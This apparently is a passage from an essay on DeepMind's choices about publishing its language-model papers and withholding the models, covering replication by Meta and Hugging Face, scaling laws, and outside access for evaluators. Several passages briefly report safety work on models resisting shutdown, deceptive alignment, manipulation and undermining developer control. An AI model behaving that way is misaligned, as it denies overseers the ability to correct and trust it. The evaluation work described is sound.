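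A year earlier he had told Axios that Google was a "huge proponent of open science" and had published almost all of its innovations, which "makes progress go faster". But in the 2026 interview he also said that slower progress "may be a good thing", because there was little time to settle the questions that general intelligence would raise. On that view, secrecy has an unintended safety benefit because it slows progress.

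The benefit is uncertain. Albergotti has asked people at leading laboratories whether secrecy slows the field, and they tend to say no, because researchers often change employers and take their ideas with them. Hassabis disagrees but gives no figure. If the laboratory staff are right, a six-month embargo keeps information more from universities and the public, who do not hire Google's staff, than from the competitors it is aimed at.

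Which papers are affected also matters more than how long they are delayed. A six-month delay would have moved the Chinchilla paper from March to September 2022, still two months before ChatGPT's release. A reluctance to publish unflattering results would have changed the Gopher paper much more, because Rae and colleagues spent pages of it on their model's false answers, biased predictions and offensive replies.

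## How others built comparable models from the papers

Within 14 to 16 months of each of DeepMind's papers on Gopher, Chinchilla and Flamingo, people could download a model with similar scores from another developer. These developers trained their models partly by following what DeepMind had published.

### The length of the wait

MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, is a simple way to measure how long others took to build models comparable to Gopher and Chinchilla. The comparison for Flamingo uses eight visual benchmarks. Sparrow and its successors have no test in common, so Sparrow's row lists the first similar chatbot that the public could use.

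| System | DeepMind's paper | First comparable model | Comparison | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | LLaMA-65B (Meta), February 2023 | MMLU: 60.0% against 63.4% | about 14 |
| Chinchilla | 29 March 2022 | Llama 2 70B (Meta), July 2023 | MMLU: 67.5% against 68.9% | about 16 |
| Flamingo | 28 April 2022 | IDEFICS 80B (Hugging Face), August 2023 | IDEFICS equal or better on 4 of 8 benchmarks | about 16 |
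| Sparrow | 22 September 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI), November 2022; usable but not downloadable | No shared test | about 2 |

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) introduced four Meta language models with about 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta at first gave the weights only to researchers who applied. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) report in *Cerebras-GPT* that they could not get access to a LLaMA model they wanted to compare with their own. Copies of the weights spread across the internet about a week after Meta's announcement.

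How long others took to match Chinchilla depends on the test. LLaMA-65B, which came 11 months after the Chinchilla paper, scored four points lower on MMLU but higher on all five common-sense tests with scores for both models. It also led by 73.0% to 64.6% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. After Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it to follow instructions, its MMLU score rose to 68.9%, above Chinchilla's. That comparison favours LLaMA because Chinchilla's score comes from a model without such training.

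ChatGPT could not search the web or cite sources when it came out, so it is an imperfect match for Sparrow. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to testers in February 2023, could do both. The first downloadable counterpart was probably the chat version of Llama 2, released ten months after Sparrow's paper. Meta trained it with human feedback, but it did not cite evidence.

These gaps don't measure how much DeepMind slowed anyone down, because their length depended on Meta, which could have released LLaMA earlier, later or not at all. DeepMind's decision caused all of the delay only in the narrow sense that there would have been no wait if it had published Gopher's weights with the paper.

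Developers with enough computing power had also caught up much sooner. Within a week of the Chinchilla paper, Google announced PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that scored 69.3% on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues cite a score of 77.4% for code-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered through its API. The table omits both models because neither could be downloaded.

### What the successors took from DeepMind

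LLaMA is the clearest example of a model based on Chinchilla's published results. Touvron and colleagues describe their training approach as "inspired by the Chinchilla scaling laws". Their largest model closely resembles Chinchilla, with 65 billion parameters and 80 layers, and Meta trained it on the same number of tokens, 1.4 trillion. By the 6ND approximation, training took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, against 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

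Meta's previous large model, OPT-175B, followed the older approach, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The Chinchilla paper appeared only five weeks before its release, too late for Meta to redesign it. Touvron and colleagues estimated that training OPT-175B took about 809,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip). LLaMA-13B took about 135,000, a sixth as many, and beat GPT-3, which is the same size as OPT-175B, on most tests.

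Only part of that saving came from Chinchilla. Touvron and colleagues took design changes from GPT-3, PaLM and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, and used different training data. They also criticised DeepMind's rule for ignoring the cost of running a model, and trained LLaMA-13B on nearly four times as much text as the rule recommends. Because of the Chinchilla paper, Meta used smaller models and more text, and went further in that direction than DeepMind had.

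DeepMind's private dataset, MassiveText, was not essential either. Meta trained LLaMA only on publicly available text, two-thirds of it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. That choice may have hurt LLaMA-65B on MMLU, where it trailed Chinchilla. Touvron and colleagues suggest it did worse because its training data included only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while DeepMind and Google had used up to two terabytes of books.

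Dey and colleagues at Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, tested DeepMind's rule by training seven models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, on a public text collection called the Pile. They too found that about 20 tokens per parameter was the most efficient ratio. A formula fitted to their models of up to 6.7 billion parameters predicted the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. They published the weights and the code. Their largest run used about a twenty-fifth of Chinchilla's compute, so the resulting model was less capable than Chinchilla.

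Flamingo was harder to copy because DeepMind had not released the trained language model, the vision network or the large collection of web pages with pictures that it depended on. Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023), in *OpenFlamingo*, replaced each with a public substitute and trained five models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters. They copied Flamingo's design and how heavily it weighted different kinds of training data. Two of the authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation, but the project still worked without Flamingo's weights, data and code.

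The 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo averaged 89% of the performance of the same-size Flamingo model across seven benchmarks. The scores below are for prompts with no examples and with 32 randomly chosen ones.

| Benchmark | Flamingo-9B, none | OpenFlamingo-9B, none | Flamingo-9B, 32 | OpenFlamingo-9B, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, captions | 79.4 | 79.5 | 106.3 | 99.5 |
| Flickr30K, captions | 61.5 | 59.5 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
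| VQAv2, general questions | 51.8 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 53.3 |
| OKVQA, outside knowledge | 44.7 | 37.8 | 51.0 | 42.4 |
| TextVQA, reading text | 31.8 | 24.2 | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| VizWiz, photographs by blind people | 28.8 | 27.5 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Hateful memes | 57.0 | 51.6 | 63.5 | 53.8 |

Without examples, OpenFlamingo slightly beat DeepMind's model on two benchmarks. It gained less from examples, and learning from examples was the main purpose of Flamingo's design. Gao and colleagues suspect the cause was their training data, which consisted mostly of sequences with few images. If they are right, lacking the web pages that DeepMind did not release held OpenFlamingo back more than any detail missing from the description of the network.

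*OBELICS* (2023) describes how Hugging Face and its partners filtered 41.2 billion Common Crawl documents down to 141 million web pages with 353 million images, more than three times as many pages as DeepMind had collected for Flamingo. They removed repetitive pages using the method that Rae and colleagues had published for MassiveText, so DeepMind's account of its filtering helped outsiders replace the data it withheld.

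The team then trained IDEFICS, which closely follows Flamingo's design, in versions with 9 billion and 80 billion parameters. IDEFICS is built on LLaMA's frozen weights instead of the Chinchilla weights used in Flamingo. Because DeepMind had not published Chinchilla's weights, Hugging Face could not build an open copy of the largest Flamingo until someone else released a strong language model.

### Authors who joined or founded competitors

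Researchers who left DeepMind also took knowledge with them. Within about a year of the Chinchilla paper, six of its 22 authors had left, four for OpenAI and two for start-ups. Jack Rae, who was first author of the Gopher paper and also worked on the Chinchilla paper, was at OpenAI by early 2023. Karen Simonyan, who co-wrote the Chinchilla and Flamingo papers, co-founded Inflection AI with Mustafa Suleyman in 2022.

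Arthur Mensch, another author of both papers, co-founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had co-written the LLaMA paper. That September, Mistral published the weights of a model with about 7 billion parameters. It scored 60.1% on MMLU, almost the same as Gopher, which was about 40 times larger.

The Chinchilla rule was already public, so these employers mainly gained knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments had failed and how to keep a run going on thousands of chips. It is hard to say how much this knowledge contributed to any later model. The moves suggest that DeepMind could not have kept the rule secret for long. Confidentiality agreements might have slowed its spread, but a researcher who knows that training on 20 tokens per parameter works much better than training on one is unlikely to recommend the older rule to a new employer.

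### Who could use the method and who needed the weights

The method in the Chinchilla paper was more useful than the finished model would have been to a company that could pay for large training runs, because the model would have saved it one run, while the method improved every later run. Meta, for example, trained LLaMA-65B on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips in about 21 days, and used about that many chips for five months to develop the whole LLaMA family.

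University laboratories had the published methods but too little computing power to apply all of them. Gao and colleagues trained each OpenFlamingo model on 64 chips, which was enough to add new layers to an existing language model but far from enough to train a large one. They could not have trained a model like Chinchilla, even knowing the best ratio of text to parameters.

The corrected version of DeepMind's formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute the method could save large companies. It predicts that a developer could have reached Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute by training a 47-billion-parameter model on about 890 billion tokens. The saving was larger for matching Chinchilla. According to the formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens, the usual amount before the paper, would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute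 to do so.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a twofold saving equals four to five months of ordinary progress, and a sevenfold saving about a year. These figures are rough because the formula describes DeepMind's own models, while Epoch's rate comes from a wider range of systems. They also hold only if competitors would have kept using the old rule for as long as DeepMind stayed silent.

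On this estimate, publishing the Chinchilla paper probably helped DeepMind's largest competitors more than withholding the model's weights hindered them. They had the money to train their own models, and some already had models of similar quality.

### Whether others had already found the rule

Hassabis defended publication partly by arguing that others also knew the result. No other laboratory is known to have published it first, so the evidence for his claim is indirect.

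OpenAI may have known the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it. According to attendees' notes from an online meeting in September 2021, its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected GPT-4 to be not much bigger than GPT-3 but to use far more compute, which would roughly fit the rule. But the notes are second-hand, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or how much text it was trained on.

The LessWrong post *is the scaling race finally on*, written a week after the paper came out, offers a weaker clue. It observes that developers had repeatedly copied GPT-3, but nobody had gone far beyond its size "and published what they found". Some may have privately discovered that extra parameters were a poor use of compute, or the cost may equally have put them off.

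Google's design of PaLM is evidence that Chinchilla's scaling rule wasn't widely known. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per parameter. Its training took over four times as much compute as Chinchilla's, but it scored less than two points higher on MMLU. If Google, DeepMind's sister company, had known the rule when it planned PaLM, it would have had good reason to build a smaller model. Meta evidently wasn't using the rule when it trained OPT-175B either.

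Others have since described the older rule as an unusual blunder. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that developers had kept their training settings close to the best available, except for the balance between model size and data, which they corrected only in 2022. Since so many expert teams made the same mistake, it was probably not obvious.

Hassabis may therefore have been right that someone else knew, but the paper still changed what other companies did. His later comments make the decision to publish harder to defend. According to notes on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *demis hassabis google deepmind the podcast*, he thinks openness is almost always good, except for dual-use technology, including artificial general intelligence. A rule for training any language model more efficiently is about as dual-use as the models themselves.

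### How much methods matter at the frontier

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 study that Chinchilla corrected, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan also predicted that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

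If methods matter this much, publishing a good one gives away more than publishing the weights of a model that competitors will soon overtake. This strengthens the case against publishing the Chinchilla paper. But Kaplan was describing recent years, and "algorithmic progress" covers much more than a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pre-training, the stage the Chinchilla rule covers. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities. A better balance between model size and amount of training text would not have produced that difference.

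A paper can also only partly pass on progress in training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, while better designs and settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. DeepMind had published its designs and settings but withheld its data, so by this measure it withheld the part that contributed more to efficiency. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, tens of thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla, and the proportions may differ at full size.

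Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better methods takes many experiments, as it did for Chinchilla. Laboratories now guard the results closely. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Companies have commercial reasons to overstate the danger of sharing, but Anthropic had invited the assessment and had something to lose by hiding its evidence.

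Falling training requirements also let more people use a published method. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) saw Kaplan's figures as bad news for proposals to publish algorithmic advances while monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs less compute than expected, some unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Another user replied that the figures cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models and that the strongest may have needed more compute. A run of 10²⁶ operations would still take about 170 times as much compute as Chinchilla, far beyond the means of the universities and small companies that had most to gain from Chinchilla's weights.

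## What the papers gave safety research and what outsiders could not test

Competitors used DeepMind's papers to build better models, and safety researchers used them too. Outsiders could copy a rule or a list of risks from a paper, but without access to the models they could not repeat DeepMind's tests or look for failures that DeepMind had missed.

### Sparrow's rules in Claude's constitution

In May 2023 Anthropic published the "constitution" behind its chatbot, Claude. This was a list of principles that a model used during training to criticise its own answers and choose between them, which reduced the need for human ratings. According to the news site ForkLog, Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and Sparrow's rules, among other sources.

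The rule on medical advice shows how Anthropic adapted Sparrow's rules. Sparrow's version forbids the agent to offer medical advice or seem to have medical expertise, but lets it answer general questions about biology and medicine. Anthropic's version has nearly the same content but tells the model to choose the response that least gives an impression of medical authority. DeepMind needed a rule that a reply either follows or breaks, because its rule model estimated the probability of a violation, while Anthropic needed a way to rank two answers. A ranking is useful for training even when both answers give medical advice, but it doesn't measure how often the model gives such advice.

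Anthropic could do this without Sparrow's weights because Glaese and colleagues had printed the rules in full. Some of the rules, which DeepMind considered unready for real use, therefore reached a public Anthropic product before DeepMind had released its own chatbot.

Anthropic has since moved away from lists. According to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the January 2026 constitution mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This partly answers Zuccarelli's objection to Sparrow that nobody can write a rule for everything.

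### From a list of risks to the Frontier Safety Framework

The list of 21 risks by Weidinger and colleagues had a less visible effect on testing. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) is a Stanford comparison of 30 models, known as HELM. It cites a 2022 paper by Weidinger and colleagues when discussing harms it had not yet tested, and notes that few language researchers were studying automated spam and fraud. Fraud was on DeepMind's list, but listing it had not led to a standard test within a year. *The AI risk repository* later built on the list, but it catalogues risks and does not provide tests for them.

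DeepMind's researchers then turned to dangers the list had left out. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed testing models for abilities that could lead to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems or help someone build a weapon. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting an attempt to shut it down.

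Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. Good behaviour in ordinary conversation would not be enough to clear such a model for release. They also say developers should delay or pause training if evaluation results are worrying, and avoid firm promises to customers or investors about release dates.

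Google DeepMind made such tests part of its policy on 17 May 2024, when it published the first Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes protective measures. The entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the areas covered as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

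Version 2.0 of the company's framework, from February 2025, dealt with deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Version 3.0 followed that September and covered models that might resist shutdown or manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. A company representative told Axios that its new tests for manipulation included studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In April 2026, version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, according to an update to Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of version 3.0.

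Some of the links between Sparrow and the framework are documented. Shevlane and colleagues cite the Sparrow paper when they recommend testing whether a model resists malicious users who want its dangerous abilities. Iason Gabriel co-wrote the list of risks, the Sparrow paper and the paper on extreme risks. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) credits DeepMind's 2024 policy to three people, including Allan Dafoe, the last-named author of the extreme-risks paper.

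Experience with Gopher or Sparrow may have led to the framework, but that is only an inference. Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar policies in 2023, so DeepMind may have been following its competitors. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that a broader discussion of such policies influenced it.

The framework concerns severe harm from very capable models, whereas Irving cited biases and other flaws as reasons for not releasing Sparrow. Sparrow would probably have fallen below every threshold, in which case the framework would have given DeepMind no reason to withhold it. Google has other safety practices for everyday failures. Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to the company unless a law requires it.

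### The models missing from HELM

The Stanford researchers created HELM because developers had been choosing their own tests. Before it, published results for the average model covered only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news. HELM raised this to 96.0% and gave every model the same prompts. Consistent prompts mattered because changing the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%. The same problem may have affected DeepMind's comparison of Gopher with earlier models.

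The HELM benchmark, by Liang and colleagues, tested 30 models from 12 organisations, none of them DeepMind. Liang and colleagues list Gopher and Chinchilla, along with Google's LaMDA and PaLM, among the announced models they could not access. HELM tested only text, so Flamingo was outside its scope.

A developer could take part in the study without releasing its model. Anthropic gave the researchers access to a private 52-billion-parameter model, and Microsoft did the same with the 530-billion-parameter model it had built with Nvidia. Google helped fund the study.

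Such access revealed a weakness in Microsoft's model. The model had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%. When the researchers made small changes to the text, such as adding typing errors, its accuracy fell to 38.9%. Nobody outside DeepMind could test whether Gopher or Chinchilla had the same weakness.

The computation required is not a convincing reason for DeepMind's absence from the Stanford study. The study used about 12.2 billion tokens in total, or roughly 406 million per model. At 140 billion operations per token, running Chinchilla on its share would have taken about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-thousandth of the compute used to train it. DeepMind would also have had to spend staff time on the tests, but the Stanford team had already written them.

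HELM did not include Gopher or PaLM, so it probably understated the gap between the models companies had and those the public could study. Among the models it tested, those with restricted access were more accurate than open ones on all the core scenarios, and Liang and colleagues expected Gopher and PaLM to be quite accurate too.

### Claims that only DeepMind could test

Outsiders could check DeepMind's methods much more easily than its models' behaviour.

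| Claim | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| About 20 training tokens per parameter is the best ratio | They could train other models and reanalyse the published chart |
| Flamingo's design lets a model learn from a few examples | They could build a copy, but with different data and a different language model |
| Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and Chinchilla 67.5% | They could not repeat the tests |
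| Gopher was worse at predicting African American English | They could look for the same pattern in other models |
| Sparrow gave plausible, supported answers 78% of the time and broke rules in 8% of adversarial conversations | They could read published transcripts but not ask new questions |

The papers give two different figures for Gopher's perplexity on Wikitext103, a test of how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Rae and colleagues report 8.12 for Gopher, but Hoffmann and colleagues give 7.75 when they compare it with Chinchilla's 7.16. The figure of 7.75 matches Gopher's score on a different test in the earlier paper, so someone may have copied the wrong number. The second team may also have measured perplexity differently. If 8.12 is right, Chinchilla's improvement was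 larger than its own paper reports, so the discrepancy does not suggest exaggeration. Anyone with access to Gopher could have rerun the test.

There are good reasons to believe most of the other results. DeepMind published many unflattering ones, and Meta's similarly trained LLaMA-65B scored close to Chinchilla. HELM also found a dialect gap in Meta's OPT-175B, whose prediction error was 1.506 bits per byte on tweets in white American English and 2.114, about 40% more, on tweets in African American English. This supports the general pattern that Rae and colleagues described, but it cannot confirm the size of the gap in Gopher.

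Leaked test questions are harder to rule out without access to the model. Researchers who could query Chinchilla could have written new exam questions and compared its scores on them with its MMLU scores. Much lower scores on the new questions would have suggested that it had seen some of the MMLU questions in training.

### Failures that appear only with many users

Some failures are too rare for a laboratory to find. Suppose a chatbot gives a particular kind of dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance that DeepMind's 14,576 adversarial conversations with versions of Sparrow would include it even once is:

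1 − (1 − 0.00001)^14,576 ≈ 14%

A public service with a million conversations a day would produce about ten such answers daily.

Users also do things that developers do not expect. Shevlane and colleagues mention new applications, new ways of writing prompts, and settings in which a model interacts with other AI systems. They recommend starting with a small release, watching what happens, and widening access as evidence of safety builds up.

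But users would suffer these failures. If ten people a day receive a dangerous answer, some may act on it before anyone reports it, and fixing the model afterwards helps only later users. A small trial doesn't fully solve this, because it may not reveal rare failures. At some point a developer has to either keep the model private or expose the public to risks it hasn't been able to measure.

That reply is a much weaker argument against giving researchers access. Many failures are common enough that a few hundred people could find them by asking different questions from the developer's staff. Sparrow's raters were all educated native English speakers in the UK, so researchers with other backgrounds could have found problems these raters would not notice. Researchers would also have known that the system was experimental and would have been unlikely to follow its medical advice.

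### Proposals for a middle way

Shevlane (2022) had proposed such a compromise in *Structured Access* while at the University of Oxford, before joining DeepMind. Under structured access, people use a model through an interface that limits what they can do and does not give them enough information to copy it. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 was an early example.

Shevlane argues that developers cannot control a technology by publishing only some of the information about it, because people who know enough to use it well usually know enough to misuse it. Microsoft tried this with the chatbot DialoGPT, publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text because it worried about offensive replies. Users could find substitutes for the code online.

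DeepMind's choice looks backwards if the concern is whether a release can be undone. It published the Chinchilla method, which it could never withdraw, but refused outsiders access to the model, even though it could have revoked that access at any time. The risk of misuse by people who could not afford to train their own model is a fair objection to a public API, but not to an interface for a few dozen approved researchers.

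Structured access can also go beyond asking a model questions. A researcher could write a program to study the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return only the results. Critics object that such schemes leave too much power with AI companies. Shevlane replies that downloading a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it, and that governments could require companies to give researchers a minimum level of access.

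In May 2022, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a review board for access to large models. A researcher would submit a plan of two or three pages, and at least three reviewers, including the developer, would judge its scientific value and risks. The developer would make the final decision, but the public would know if the developer went against the board's advice.

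The same post describes an even more cautious option, developer-mediated access, in which the company runs an outsider's test itself. This is slow and does not suit research in which each question depends on the last answer. But it would have been enough for HELM, which recommended it again that November.

DeepMind does not appear to have offered any of these arrangements for the four models. Paid participants talked to Sparrow, but DeepMind set their tasks. The company almost certainly knew of the idea, since Liang and colleagues thank Gabriel and Weidinger, both DeepMind researchers, for their insights. It had also done something similar with AlphaFold in 2020 when, as Shevlane notes, it gave biologists the program's predictions for coronavirus proteins but not the program itself.

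By May 2023, DeepMind's own researchers were recommending that developers let external researchers study their models, probably through an API, and have independent auditors judge whether a model was safe to release (Shevlane et al., 2023).

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies now go further than the proposals of 2022. In February and March 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the access included the models' raw chains of thought, the text they write while working through a problem. Google thus gave outsiders access to unreleased models, which DeepMind had not done with Gopher.

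In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

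METR's November assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research had looser terms, which let the company redact any non-public information. Despite the heavy redactions, METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Readers know how much is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of the missing material.

OpenAI's version is narrower. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

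Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

Evaluators want to work inside companies partly because testing a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The danger can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

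In 2022 a team with this kind of access to DeepMind could have settled several questions that the lab's papers leave open. It could have searched MassiveText for MMLU questions and checked the losses from the Chinchilla training runs, which Epoch AI later had to recover from a chart. If the team had arrived a year or two earlier, it would have known about Gopher before DeepMind announced it and could have reported how much of the delay DeepMind spent on safety.

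Six people would have been less useful for studying how the models treated different groups of users, because that work needs testers with many languages and backgrounds. The 2026 arrangements are also meant to address AI agents that can take actions inside a company's systems, while Gopher could only continue text. If several research groups had been allowed to send ordinary queries to the 2022 models, they would have answered many of the open questions at a much lower cost.

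Few organisations could have supplied an embedded team in 2022. Even in May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues described the supply of independent auditors as under-developed. But by November 2022 the Stanford group had already run 42 test scenarios on private models from Anthropic and Microsoft.
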